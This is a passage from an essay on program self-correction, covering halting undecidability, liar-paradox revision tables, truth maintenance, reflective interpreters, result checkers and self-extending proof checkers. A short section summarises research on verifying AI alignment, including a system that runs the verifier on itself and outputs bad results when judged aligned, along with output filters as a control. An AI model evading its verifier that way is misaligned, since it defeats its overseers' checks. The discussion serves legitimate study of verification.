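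So no checker can examine every program, always answer and always be right, but a program can still be right about itself. In another message in the 2006 discussion, Laureano Luna had claimed that no sound Turing machine can solve the halting problem when given its own code. hendrik (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Fallacy*, answered with a machine that ignores its input and always outputs "yes". This machine halts on every input, so "yes" is the correct answer when it is given its own code. It doesn't examine the code, but it is still a counterexample to Luna's claim.

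Fenner's notes contain two results that limit repairers as well as checkers. One is that no program can replace every program with the shortest program that does the same thing. If one could, we could use it to list infinitely many shortest programs, then write a program that searches the list for one longer than itself and imitates it. Our program would be shorter than a shortest program that does the same thing, which is a contradiction. A repairer that tried to make every program as short as possible would therefore fail on some programs.

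The other result is closer to ordinary debugging. Some programs answer "yes" whenever they should, but sometimes run forever when the answer should be "no". A corrected version that always answers may well exist, but Fenner shows that no repair program can produce one in every case where it does. The proof uses a program that gets its own corrected version from the repair program and then gives the opposite answers.

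### Turing's version of 1936

Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, which is usually credited with the halting theorem. Turing asked whether a machine is circle-free, meaning that it prints digits forever, and proved that no machine can decide this for every machine. In 1952 Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument about stopping, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

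*Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (Hehner 2020) reprints the central paragraph of Turing's proof. Turing supposed that there was a tester for circle-free machines and put it inside a machine H. H goes through all machine descriptions in order, and when it finds the nth circle-free machine, it computes and prints that machine's nth digit. Eventually H reaches its own description. The tester cannot report that H is circular, because H was set up to go on printing digits forever. But if the tester reports that H is circle-free, H must compute its own next digit. To do so, it repeats all its work up to the same point, where it again needs the digit it is trying to compute. It never finds that digit, so it is circular after all. The program in Fenner's exercise runs into much the same problem when it tries to get a result by running itself.

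Hamkins and Nenu explain that deciding whether a machine is circle-free is strictly harder than deciding whether a program halts. If a program halts, we can confirm it by waiting long enough. To confirm that a machine is circle-free, we would have to establish that for every number n it eventually prints n digits, and no amount of waiting does that. Because the circle-free problem is harder, Turing's theorem that no machine can solve it is weaker than the halting theorem. But he used it to prove that no machine can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is practically the halting problem.

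The word "circular" is also misleading, because a circular machine need not repeat itself. Hamkins and Nenu imagine a program that prints a digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. If there are only finitely many pairs (nobody knows), the program eventually stops printing digits but keeps searching larger and larger numbers. They add that repeating loops are the easy case, because one can recognise them once they occur. A program caught in alternating correction could therefore detect its loop. The sorting program with two incompatible checkers, for example, could keep a list of the workers it had already tried, and it would soon find a repeat.

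### What the theorems leave possible

McCarthy (2006) made much the same distinction on 8 October, during Syropoulos and Ozkural's argument. He wrote that a program can examine itself unless somebody takes special measures to prevent it, and that it can find many of its bugs that way. It might detect conditions under which it would divide by zero, or find the simpler kinds of infinite loop. He did not think this was customary, but nothing in Turing's or Gödel's results rules it out. Those results rule out a program that always decides whether a version of itself with unlimited memory will stop, but a program that sometimes decides this is possible.

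A checker of this kind can answer "sound", "faulty" or "unknown". If it gives one of the first two answers only when it has established the fact, it is never wrong. The contrary sorter no longer produces a contradiction. If the checker answers "unknown" and the contrary sorter then sorts every list correctly, the contrary sorter is sound and the checker did not find that out. We can also turn a checker that may run forever into one that answers "unknown" by giving it a time limit. But a checker that answers "unknown" about everything is never wrong either, so we have to judge such checkers by how often they give a definite verdict.

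McCarthy also described a finite version of the theorem. A program can easily determine whether another program will stop within n steps by running it for n steps. But no program can always give the right answer in much less than n steps. If one could always answer in a tenth of the time, another program could use this method to check whether it would itself stop within a million steps, and get the answer after about 100,000. It could then make the answer wrong by running past a million steps if the answer was yes, or stopping immediately if it was no. A predictor that needs the full million steps avoids this problem because the program gets the answer too late to contradict it. So in the worst case, a program cannot predict its own behaviour much faster than by running.

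Halting is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite, as Stoddart (2017) shows in *The Halting Paradox*. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. A monitor with another n bits can count the program's moves. If the program has not stopped after 2ⁿ moves, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will never stop. But the count can take too long to be practical. For a computer with 300 bits of memory, which can store fewer than forty letters, the monitor might have to count about 2 × 10⁹⁰ moves.

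According to Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, we need a much larger computer to establish a property of a smaller one, a still larger one to establish anything about that, and so on. This regress prevents us from having a verdict on every computer in the series, but it doesn't prevent us from having a correct one on the first.

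### Programs that are easier to check

The theorems are about checkers that must handle any program. A programmer can avoid much of the difficulty by writing only programs of a kind that is easy to check. Suppose the worker in the sorting program can change a list only by swapping two neighbouring numbers. Swaps never remove a number, so the worker cannot turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, and no checker has to look for that fault. The worker could still put the numbers in the wrong order.

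Robert Boyer and J Moore constructed a computer-verified proof of the halting theorem in a logic with a similar restriction. As Hehner describes it, every definition that refers to itself must be sure to terminate. Boyer and Moore could define a test for whether a program stops within n steps, but because of this restriction they could not even state in that logic the question of whether it ever stops.

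Melo and colleagues call an AI system aligned if a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output given the input, approves the system's output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide for every system whether it is aligned, since a system could run the verifier on its own code and produce a bad output whenever the result is "aligned". Melo and colleagues recommend instead that developers start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties, from which they can build infinitely many systems guaranteed to have those properties too.

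The simplest design that Melo and colleagues propose is a filter, which checks each output with the judge before releasing it and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. This guarantees approval, but it would be less helpful for the sorting program. The only acceptable output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3, so the filter would need a correct sorter to supply the replacement, unless the judge also accepted a message such as "no answer". A judge that didn't check for missing numbers would also approve 1, 3. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

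The filter also needs an output to examine, which is why Melo, Máximo and colleagues want systems that always stop. A simple neural network always finishes because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their work, notes that developers prevent this by limiting the number of steps. But an agent that runs the model repeatedly in an outer loop may again fail to stop. They suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces it into a final state. They would like few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to analyse each one.

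The title of the 2025 paper overstates what guaranteed halting achieves. According to the 2024 version, guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. Even decidability requires a limit on the inputs. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some other program for n steps, and prints "bad" if that program has stopped by then and "good" if it has not. It stops on every input, but deciding whether it *ever* prints "bad" means deciding whether the other program ever stops, which is the halting problem. In the neural-network example, the claim of decidability is correct because the inputs have a fixed length of L bits, which leaves only 2ᴸ of them to check, although checking them all would usually take far too long.

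### A dissenting view of the halting problem

Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agrees that nobody can write the predictor but denies that this shows a limit on computation. He describes a procedure called "twist", which runs itself again if the statement "execution of twist terminates" is true and stops if it is false. To finish the procedure, a programmer only has to replace the statement with "true" or "false", but neither is correct. Since a computer can write either word, Hehner concludes that the specification is inconsistent, like the sentence "This sentence is false."

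He thinks it may also matter who answers. Carol cannot correctly answer the question "Can Carol correctly answer 'no' to this question?", but Dave can, by saying "no". Similarly, no Pascal program can predict halting for all Pascal programs, but perhaps a Python program could. This is because a Pascal program cannot call the Python program and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Stoddart supports Hehner with a language that has only three programs. One stops at once, one loops forever, and the third applies the halting test to itself and does the opposite of what the test reports. Neither answer is correct for the third program. Stoddart then changes the specification so that the test may report an error when the third program calls it. He can implement this version. He accepts that we can define some things we cannot compute, and gives a sequence from Turing's 1936 paper as an example,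 but he doesn't think halting is one of them.

The standard reply is that halting is well defined for any finished program. Hamkins and Nenu's classification treats it as an existential claim. The program stops if there is a finite computation that ends, and otherwise it does not. "Twist" and Stoddart's third program are unfinished until somebody supplies the code of the test they use. If that test always reports "stops", the third program loops forever, so the correct answer is "never stops" and the test is wrong. Any other test also produces a definite program that the test gets wrong or fails to answer for, so no program can give all the correct answers, even though they exist.

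The standard reply to the Python suggestion is that somebody could translate the Python predictor into Pascal. The translation would give the same answers about the same texts, and whether a finished program stops does not depend on which program makes the prediction. So the translation would be a correct predictor written in Pascal, which everyone agrees is impossible. Hehner objects that nobody has shown that halting is independent of the predictor, but he admits that computer scientists almost unanimously accept the standard view and that his own reason for preferring the other is weak. The standard reply seems right to me in substance, but the dispute matters little for self-correction. The checker in a self-aware program is usually in the same language and on the same computer as the rules it checks, and Hehner agrees that in that case no checker can be right about every program.

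### Missed faults and endless correction

The halting theorem is a reason to doubt that programs could find all their faults, though Syropoulos offered it as a reason to doubt that they could correct themselves at all. Endless correction needs a checker that keeps reporting faults. When a checker misses a fault, it reports nothing, so the repairer does nothing and correction stops, as happens in the original sorting program.

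A checker that has to answer every time may also reject a sound worker, and the repairer might then keep rewriting the worker for no reason. Allowing the checker to answer "unknown" removes the need to guess. A checker without a time limit might run forever on a single rule, in which case the program makes no corrections at all. Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that a program can find many of its faults, but false if it means that some checker can find every fault in every program. Neither reading leads to an endless series of corrections, because undecidability leaves some faults unfound, and a program does not go on correcting faults it has not found.

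## Rules that declare themselves faulty

One kind of rule always gives a checker something to correct. Its fault is self-referential, meaning that the fault lies in what the rule states about its own soundness. The sorting program's faults were not of this kind, because the worker dropped repeated numbers whatever the checker's verdict.

### Three tables of verdicts

Suppose the sorting program records a verdict on each of its rules, 1 for sound and 0 for faulty. Some of the rules are statements about these verdicts, and a rule of this kind is sound if it is true. In each round, the checker reads the current verdicts, determines which statements are true, and records new verdicts.

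One rule reads "The verdict on this rule is 'faulty'." If the current verdict is 1, the statement is false, so the checker changes the verdict to 0 ("faulty"). That makes the statement true, so in the next round the checker changes the verdict back to 1.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-denying rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is the liar paradox, usually stated as "This sentence is not true", in the form of a program. The contradiction causes a loop only if the program also has an instruction to repeat the check until the verdicts stop changing. A checker that ran for only one round would record 0 and stop. Passamonti's claim that a self-contradictory program could run forever or crash omits the condition that the check must repeat.

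Two rules can have the same problem even if neither refers to itself. Suppose rule A reads "B is faulty" and rule B reads "A is sound". If the checker updates both verdicts at once, the new verdict on A is the opposite of the old verdict on B, and the new verdict on B is the same as the old verdict on A.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "B is faulty" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
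| B: "A is sound" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The verdicts return to their starting values after four rounds. All four possible combinations appear along the way, so this mixed pair cycles whatever the starting verdicts. It also cycles if the checker updates the rules one at a time.

Now suppose that each rule states that the other is faulty. The result depends on the starting point.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
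|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting with A sound and B faulty* | | | | |
| A: "B is faulty" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: "A is faulty" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Starting with both sound* | | | | |
| A: "B is faulty" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: "A is faulty" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This opposed pair has two stable combinations, A sound with B faulty and the reverse. If the rules start out both sound or both faulty, the pair alternates between those two states, but only because the checker updates both rules at once. If the checker updates A first and uses the new verdict to update B, the pair settles immediately.

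If each rule in a loop makes one statement about the next, the number of "faulty" statements determines whether the loop has a stable set of verdicts. "The next rule is sound" passes the verdict on unchanged, and "the next rule is faulty" reverses it. If the number of reversals is even, they cancel out, and there are exactly two stable sets of verdicts, each the opposite of the other. If the number is odd, any verdict we assume for a rule comes back reversed, so there is no stable set. A loop of twenty rules with a single "faulty" therefore has no stable set, just like a rule that declares itself faulty.

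Loops with an even number of negations have a different weakness. A rule that reads "The verdict on this rule is 'sound'" contains no negations, and it keeps whatever verdict it starts with. Correction ends at once, but nothing in the rule shows whether the verdict is right.

### Revision sequences and fixed points

Philosophers have studied tables like these in the revision theory of truth, which Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta conceived independently and which first appeared in print in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap published the standard account in 1993. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains, one starts with a hypothesis about which sentences are true, works out which sentences would be true if it were correct, takes the result as the next hypothesis, and repeats. A sentence is stable if its truth value eventually stops changing, and categorically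 true if it becomes stably true from every starting hypothesis.

The liar sentence is never stable, because its value keeps alternating. The sentence "This sentence is true" is always stable, but its value depends on the starting hypothesis, so it is not categorical. The theory distinguishes these two kinds of sentence by describing how the reasoning behaves, and does not try to remove the paradox.

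It also shows that counting negations is not enough when a statement has several parts. The encyclopedia gives an example with three sentences, here called P, Q and R:

- P: "Q is true or R is true."
- Q: "P is true."
- R: "P is not true."

An odd loop makes endless alternation possible but not inevitable. The loop from P to R and back contains one negation, yet the values settle. Whatever the starting hypothesis says about P, one of Q and R comes out true in the next round. That makes P true in the round after, and it stays true. From the third round on, P and Q are true and R is not.

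With infinitely many sentences, revision can go on forever without alternation. Suppose the first sentence is a logical truth, each later one states that the sentence before it is true, and a separate sentence states that all of them are true. If every sentence starts as false, each round makes one more of them true, but the sentence about all of them is still false after any finite number of rounds. Revision theorists extend the sequence beyond every finite round, where that sentence becomes true and stays true. A computer can't do this, so the example would be a case of endless extension for it. The liar sentence keeps alternating even in the additional rounds.

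Saul Kripke's 1975 theory avoids alternation by allowing sentences to be neither true nor false. A fixed point is an assignment of values in which "S is true" always has the same value as S. One way to reach a fixed point is to start with every sentence undecided and give a sentence a value only when the facts and the values already assigned settle it. "Snow is white" gets its value from the colour of snow, and then "'Snow is white' is true" gets the same value. The liar sentence never gets a value, because its value would have to come from itself. The procedure never changes a value it has assigned, so the values cannot alternate.

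### Reasoning programs with the same fault

Programs that keep track of reasons for beliefs can have the same problem. In the late 1970s, Jon Doyle at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed what he called a truth maintenance system. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes it as a part of a problem-solving program that collects deductions otherwise scattered through the program's text. *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) formally describes the version Doyle published in 1979.

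The system labels each belief "in" or "out". A justification for a belief lists other beliefs that must be in and beliefs that must be out. The second list allows default reasoning, which *An Assumption Based TMS* expresses as "Unless there is evidence to the contrary infer A". The labels are acceptable if every belief with a justification that applies is in, and if the beliefs that are in can be ordered so that each depends only on the presence of earlier ones.

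The requirement about order excludes circular justifications. In one of Beck's examples, beliefs c and d justify each other, and c has another justification that applies as long as e is out. While e is out, that justification makes c in, and d follows from c. When e comes in, c and d have only each other for support, so the system has to label both out, even though they were in before.

Odd loops cause more trouble. Suppose the only justification is "p if not p". When the system receives it, p is out, so the justification applies. The system labels p in, records p as its own support, and stops instead of looping forever. But its answer is wrong, because the justification no longer applies once p is in, and the belief has no other valid reason. The correct result is that no acceptable set of labels exists.

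Doyle's procedure never stops when given the two justifications "a if not b" and "b if a", which have the same structure as the mixed pair. It first labels both beliefs "unknown". It then labels a "in", assuming that b will be "out". But if a is "in", b must be "in" too, which removes the reason for a, so the procedure resets both labels to "unknown" and begins again. Starting with b leads to the same reset.

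Beck also shows that the procedure can run forever even when there is no paradox. In the program with c, d and e, an acceptable set of labels exists after e comes in. At one point the procedure has labelled a out by assuming that b is out, and then finds that b should be in. It resets both, and finishes correctly if it deals with b first. If it deals with a first, it labels a out for the same reason as before and returns to the state it has just left. Shuffling the order at random eventually gets it out of the loop. The opposed pair's alternation also depended on the timing of the updates.

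*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) gave an exact test for acceptable conclusions that does not depend on the order in which a program works. One guesses a set of conclusions, deletes every rule with a condition "not q" where q is in the guess, and removes the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess satisfies them. If the conclusions that follow from the remaining rules are exactly the guessed set, that set is a stable model.

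The program "p if not p" has no stable model. If we guess that there are no conclusions, the condition "not p" is satisfied, so the rule becomes "p" and the result contains p. If we guess p, the rule is deleted and nothing follows. Each guess leads to the other, as in the table for the self-denying rule. The program consisting of "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two stable models, one containing only p and the other only q, like the opposed pair.

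In ordinary logic, "if not p, then p" is true whenever p is true, so it is not a paradox. But Gelfond and Lifschitz read "not p" as meaning that the program gives no grounds for believing p, so the rule makes the absence of grounds for p into a ground for p. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that other researchers arrived at the same idea independently. Programmers later built software that searches for stable models.

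### What the remedies cost

A program can avoid alternating endlessly by detecting the loop, as the sorting program could by keeping a list of the workers it had tried. If each round produces n verdicts, some combination of them must recur within 2ⁿ rounds. The mixed pair repeats after four rounds, but a set of thirty rules could run for more than a billion rounds before repeating.

Detection also does not settle what the verdicts should be. The opposed pair has stable verdicts but cycles from some starting points, so the program would have to search for the stable ones. Beck cites Charles Elkan's proof that deciding whether a network of Doyle's kind has an acceptable set of labels is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A simple test for self-supporting beliefs would catch "p if not p" but miss longer odd loops.

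*Allowing a third verdict* stops the alternation by leaving the self-denying rule undecided, but it may leave some harmless rules undecided too. In most versions of the three-valued approach, P, Q and R are all neither true nor false, although revision gives each a definite value. In one popular version, even the statement that every sentence is either true or not true has no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some other versions avoid this when there is no vicious self-reference.

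Gupta and Belnap raise the more serious objection that the third verdict works only if the language cannot state that a sentence lacks the value "true" for whatever reason. A rule might read, "This rule is faulty or undecided." If it is undecided, its statement is true, so it should be sound. If it is sound, its statement is false, and the alternation begins again. To block such rules, a programmer has to prevent them from using the fact that a verdict is missing, even though a self-aware program can easily look that fact up in its own records.

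Ranking the rules prevents the loop. A rule can then apply "not" only to conclusions of lower rank, so no chain of negations can lead back to where it started. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth is similarly restricted to languages that do not contain their own word for "true". Gelfond and Lifschitz show that every ranked program has exactly one stable model, and they mention a database system, NAIL!, that did not accept unranked programs.

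Such a ban also excludes useful rules. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the example of a game in which a position is winning if there is a move from it to a position that is not winning. This rule defines "winning" in terms of "not winning", so it can't be ranked, and the ban excludes it whatever the moves are. Yet the rule causes no trouble if the only move is from position 1 to position 2. Position 2 has no moves, so it is not winning, position 1 is winning, and the program has one stable model. If we add a move from 2 back to 1, the program becomes ambiguous because it has two stable models, with a different winning position in each.

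*Dropping the offending rule* is the simplest remedy for the self-denying rule, which only describes its own verdict. In a longer loop, it may be unclear which rule to drop. For example, removing either rule in the mixed pair stops the cycling, and each is harmless on its own.

Programmers also write some odd loops deliberately. To forbid a combination of conclusions, a programmer can write "x if the forbidden combination holds and not x", where x appears nowhere else. If the combination does not hold, the rule has no effect. If it does hold, the rule acts like "p if not p", so no set of conclusions containing the combination can be a stable model. A program that automatically dropped such rules would no longer exclude the combinations they forbid.

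Doyle handled forbidden combinations differently. When his system derived a special belief representing a contradiction, it added new justifications to prevent that derivation. Beck points out that the labels accepted after these additions may not be acceptable under the original justifications. The system removes the contradiction by changing the problem, and somebody still has to decide whether the change was an improvement.

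### Whether brains do better

Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, claim that computers get caught in endless loops over the liar sentence, while people can reason about it. They propose a model of the brain with two interacting parts, one for conscious awareness and one for inference. The brain in their model is never aware of a statement and its negation at the same time. In a twelve-step deduction of a related paradox, it reaches one conclusion near the end, reaches the opposite conclusion in the next step, and finally remembers having reached both. They add that people pay less attention to a task as they repeat it, so something else eventually distracts them from the loop.

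A program can do the same things. The table for the self-denying rule also spreads the contradiction over time, because the program never records both 1 and 0 for the rule in the same round. If the program keeps its earlier verdicts, it can compare them and detect the loop, much as a person can by remembering both conclusions. A limit on the number of rounds, or an interruption by another task, takes the place of fading attention. The model itself runs in separate steps, has a finite number of states for each unit, and determines the next state from the present one. An ordinary computer could simulate it if someone supplied the details that Fraser and colleagues leave unspecified.

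Fraser and colleagues contrast the brain with a machine that has to decide on a fixed truth value. The difference is in the tasks more than between brains and computers. A person who had to keep answering "true" or "false" until the answer was correct would never finish either, and a computer that may answer "undecided" or give up can stop. Fraser and colleagues do not claim to remove the contradiction, and they concede that contradictions avoided in this way reappear at a higher level. A contradiction also reappears when a rule can mention the third verdict, "undecided".

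The paper also describes Turing machines as feed-forward systems without the causal feedback found in brains. But a Turing machine can read symbols that it wrote earlier, which is enough feedback for all the remedies above. The kind of feedback the paper means matters to integrated information theory, which tries to explain consciousness by the causal structure of a physical system. Lacking that structure would not imply that computers must get stuck. The argument about attention relies on general knowledge of how people learn, and the paper reports no experiment on people thinking about the liar sentence.

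### How much of the objection depends on these rules

The objection's fourth premise, that every correction requires another, is true of the self-denying rule because each new verdict makes itself wrong. But most rules are not about their own verdicts. If the checker changes its verdict on the worker from "sound" to "faulty", the worker keeps sorting as before, and recording the new verdict does not make it less accurate. The contrary program in the halting proof changes its behaviour in response to a verdict, but someone has to design it to do so.

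Alternating correction does not require self-reference, either. The sorting program with two incompatible checkers alternated even though no rule in it referred to its own soundness. Ranking the rules or adding a third verdict would not produce a worker that met both standards, so somebody would have to give up one of them.

To generalize from these cases, the objector would have to show that every self-aware program contains an odd loop that never settles. A program's ability to read its own rules makes such a loop possible but does not create one. A program that adds rules to itself might create one by accident, for example by adding "b if a" to the justification "a if not b", which is harmless on its own. This risk is a good reason to limit repeated checks, but it doesn't show that programs without such loops cannot correct themselves.

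The original sorting program's checker, which passed itself, was closer to a rule that declares itself sound, since its verdict was wrong but stable.

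## Who checks the rules that do the correcting

If a faulty checker approves itself, the program needs another rule to correct it, and that rule may be faulty too. Premises 3 and 4 depend on this regress of checkers. In 1895, Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue about a similar regress in logic.

### The tortoise and the checker

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles expects the tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise replies that it has not yet accepted a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, but then it wants another statement (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.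 Achilles keeps adding premises to his notebook, and the tortoise never has to accept Z.

The usual lesson is that drawing a conclusion is different from accepting one more premise. In 1903 Bertrand Russell distinguished "if p, then q", which a person can accept without believing p or q, from "p, therefore q", which is a step a person takes. The philosopher Peter Winch wrote in 1958 that learning to infer is learning to do something. People can follow a rule without first stating and approving it.

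A computer can also follow a rule without another rule telling it to. Suppose the sorting program's checker contains the instruction "If any number in the output is smaller than the one before it, report the worker as faulty." Given the output 3, 1, the computer makes the report without a further instruction to obey instructions whose conditions hold. If it needed one, it would need another to obey that one, and so on, and no program would ever run. In Turing's description, a part of the computer called the control makes it obey its stored instructions in the right order. He wrote that the control "is so constructed that this necessarily happens".

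So a correcting rule can act without another rule to authorise it, but it may still be a bad rule. The tortoise's regress is about permission to use a rule, while the owner of the sorting program wants to know whether the checker's results are right.

The two questions arise together if the program has a standing order never to use a rule until a checker has passed it. The first check would need a checker that had not itself been checked, which the order forbids. The program would therefore never make its first correction, rather than loop through corrections forever. The programmer has to exempt at least one rule from the order and needs some reason for choosing that one. The programmer could exempt a level that the program cannot change, use a level that applies to itself, or make the last checker simple enough for people to judge for themselves.

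### A level that never changes

Douglas Hofstadter answered the tortoise in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in a passage reproduced in the Rutgers course notes *Lecture 6 Quotes*. He wrote that the lowest-level rules are part of the hardware, and "they run without permission". He thought the same was true of people, who can change their mental rules, and the rules for changing them, but cannot change how their neurons work by thinking.

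His example from computing is Lisp, a programming language in which programs can easily rewrite their own structure. On one level the program changes itself, but on another the only program running is the interpreter, which carries out Lisp instructions, and the changes are only changes to its data. This is much like Turing's division between a machine's fixed rules and its changeable ones.

Hofstadter also used the idea against a man he calls Samuel, who had argued that a computer never wants anything because somebody else programmed it. On Hofstadter's reading, which he admits is a caricature, only a program that had programmed itself from nothing could satisfy Samuel, and people do not meet that standard either. Requiring a self-correcting program to have invented all its correcting rules would be equally unreasonable.

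With this design, the owner has to trust that the unchanging level is right. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes when he found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. No program could change the circuits, but programmers worked around the fault with software that detected the risky divisors and multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing, which does not change the correct answer. A program can therefore compensate for a fault in a level it cannot change, once somebody has found the fault.

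### An infinite tower of interpreters

Brian Cantwell Smith presented the language 3-Lisp in his 1982 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*. The language was for programs that, as Wand and Friedman put it in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, "know about their text" and the context in which they run. Every 3-Lisp program runs on an interpreter that is itself a 3-Lisp program, so that interpreter runs on another one, and so on without end.

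A computer can run such a program because almost all the interpreters do nothing unusual, as des Rivières (1983) explained in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, a draft written at Xerox PARC. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter at level 1, that interpreter's interpreter at level 2, and so on. The user can write a special procedure that runs at level 1 and receives the expression that the interpreter was about to process, the current values of the variables, and a record of what to do with the result. Such a procedure lets a program alter how the computer runs it, for example by abandoning a calculation halfway through.

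Des Rivières called a level "boring" if it processes only the standard code that the interpreter uses to interpret itself. A program's degree of introspection is the lowest number above which every level is boring. Ordinary programs have degree 1, because level 1 processes the user's program, while level 2 processes only the standard interpreter. A program that runs its own code at level 1 has degree 2.

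A computer that can run programs of degree 1 directly can run a program of degree 2 by putting one copy of the interpreter in between, a program of degree 3 by putting in two, and so on. If the degree is not given in advance, the computer can start with no copies and restart with one more whenever it meets something it cannot handle. The restarts end if the degree is finite. Des Rivières thought it reasonable to require this only for finite degrees, just as nobody expects a procedure that calls itself forever to finish.

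A program could have one general method for checking any checker, and apply it one level higher only when a question arose there. The hierarchy of checkers would have no top, but the program would use only finitely many levels. The regress would therefore not stop the program from running, but the higher levels would add no assurance, because they would all use the same method and share any gap in it.

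The infinite tower also depends on an ordinary program outside it, which des Rivières calls G. The real computer runs G, which has to behave as if the tower existed, and nothing in the tower can edit it. The interpreter's 3-Lisp text also leaves out the detection and handling of errors, so a 3-Lisp program could rewrite much of its interpreter but not the built-in rules that detect errors.

Des Rivières wanted a faster method that would add levels when they were needed and remove them when they became boring again. Removing levels is risky because the user's code may have left what he called a "time bomb" at a higher level, which would go off after that level was removed. He thought it would generally be very difficult to tell whether removal was safe. The owner of a self-correcting program faces a similar difficulty in deciding when to stop watching a newly repaired checker.

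### Checking the answer

An unchanging level and a self-applying tower both give the program a place to stop, but neither gives its owner much reason to trust the rules at that place. A checker much simpler than the program it checks is easier to trust. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed such checkers. They judge the program's output for the one input the user cares about, without trying to establish that the program is right for every input.

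UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a result checker by two requirements. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must always report that it is correct. If the program's output for the present input is wrong, the checker must report a bug with very high probability. If the program is faulty but its output for this input is right, the checker may give either verdict. This is how result checking avoids Rice's theorem, which applies to verdicts about a program's behavior on all inputs.

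For the sorting program, the checker has to test that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. It could do the second test by sorting the input itself, but that would repeat the worker's job. A simpler way is to pick a random number z, subtract each number in the list from z, and multiply the results. The order of the numbers does not affect the product.

If the input is 3, 1, 3 and z is 10, the product is 7 × 9 × 7, or 441. The correct output 1, 3, 3 also gives 441, but the faulty output 1, 3, which is missing a 3, gives 9 × 7, or 63, so the checker reports a bug. The checker misses this fault only if z is 1, 3 or 4. Both products are 0 when z is 1 or 3, and both are 3 when z is 4. A checker that picks z at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 therefore misses the fault three times in a thousand, or nine times in a million if it runs the test twice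 with independent choices of z.

If two lists of at most n numbers differ in more than their order, their products agree for at most n values of z. The checker can make the risk of missing a difference as small as its owner likes by choosing z from a larger range. For long lists the products get very large, so a practical version would keep only the remainders after division by a large prime. Deavours implemented a probabilistic checker for sorting with hash functions, which turn long data into short codes.

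Fast sorting methods are fairly intricate, while this check needs one pass through each list. Blum and Kannan required a checker to take less time than the program as inputs get longer, so nobody can use a second copy of the program, with the same fault, as the checker. The UC Davis notes illustrate the need for checkers with a fast method of multiplying matrices. Programmers trying to be efficient may write more complicated code, which may have more bugs.

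Owners still have to trust the checker's own code, its source of random numbers, the computer it runs on, and the standard it applies. Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004), in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, examined checkers from LEDA, a commercial library of programs for combinatorial and geometric problems. They found a logical error in the checker for a program that calculates the greatest possible flow through a network. They also warned that writing checkers takes ingenuity and knowledge of the subject, and that people make mistakes. Premise 3 is therefore true of real checkers in professional software. A result checker also only detects errors, so, like the output filter described earlier, it needs something else to supply a correct replacement, such as a slow sorting method that is easy to get right.

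### A proof checker that approves its replacements

Theorem provers are programs that construct or check proofs in a formal logic, and engineers use them to verify hardware and software. Many are large programs that rely on a small checker. A prover satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out its proofs in a form that a simple program can check. However complicated the prover is, the simple program will reject an invalid step.

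Other systems build the checker into the prover as a kernel, a small part that every proof has to pass through. The kernel of one such prover, HOL Light, has about 400 lines of code (Davis and Myreen, 2015, *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*).

The drawback is that a simple kernel accepts only simple steps, so a proof about a complicated program may need an enormous number of them. Jared Davis built Milawa, a prover whose kernel can replace its own proof checker with a more powerful one. The kernel has 1,700 lines, of which the first 800 are the original checker. The "switch" command installs a new checker only if the user has proved a "fidelity claim" about it with the current checker. The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a full proof of that formula that the original checker would accept, though nobody has to write it out.

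For example, the level 2 checker can derive "B or A" from "A or B" in one step instead of the two basic steps the original checker takes. Level 2 adds 26 such rules. Davis needed 4,188 theorems to prove level 2's fidelity, and the proofs took up 1.7 gigabytes. The level 2 checker then checked the fidelity claim for level 3, and each level checked the next in the same way up to level 11, which can apply whole sequences of proof-finding methods as a single step.

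For one fairly difficult theorem, a level 2 proof took nearly nine hours to check and a level 11 proof took less than three minutes. Attempts to construct a level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

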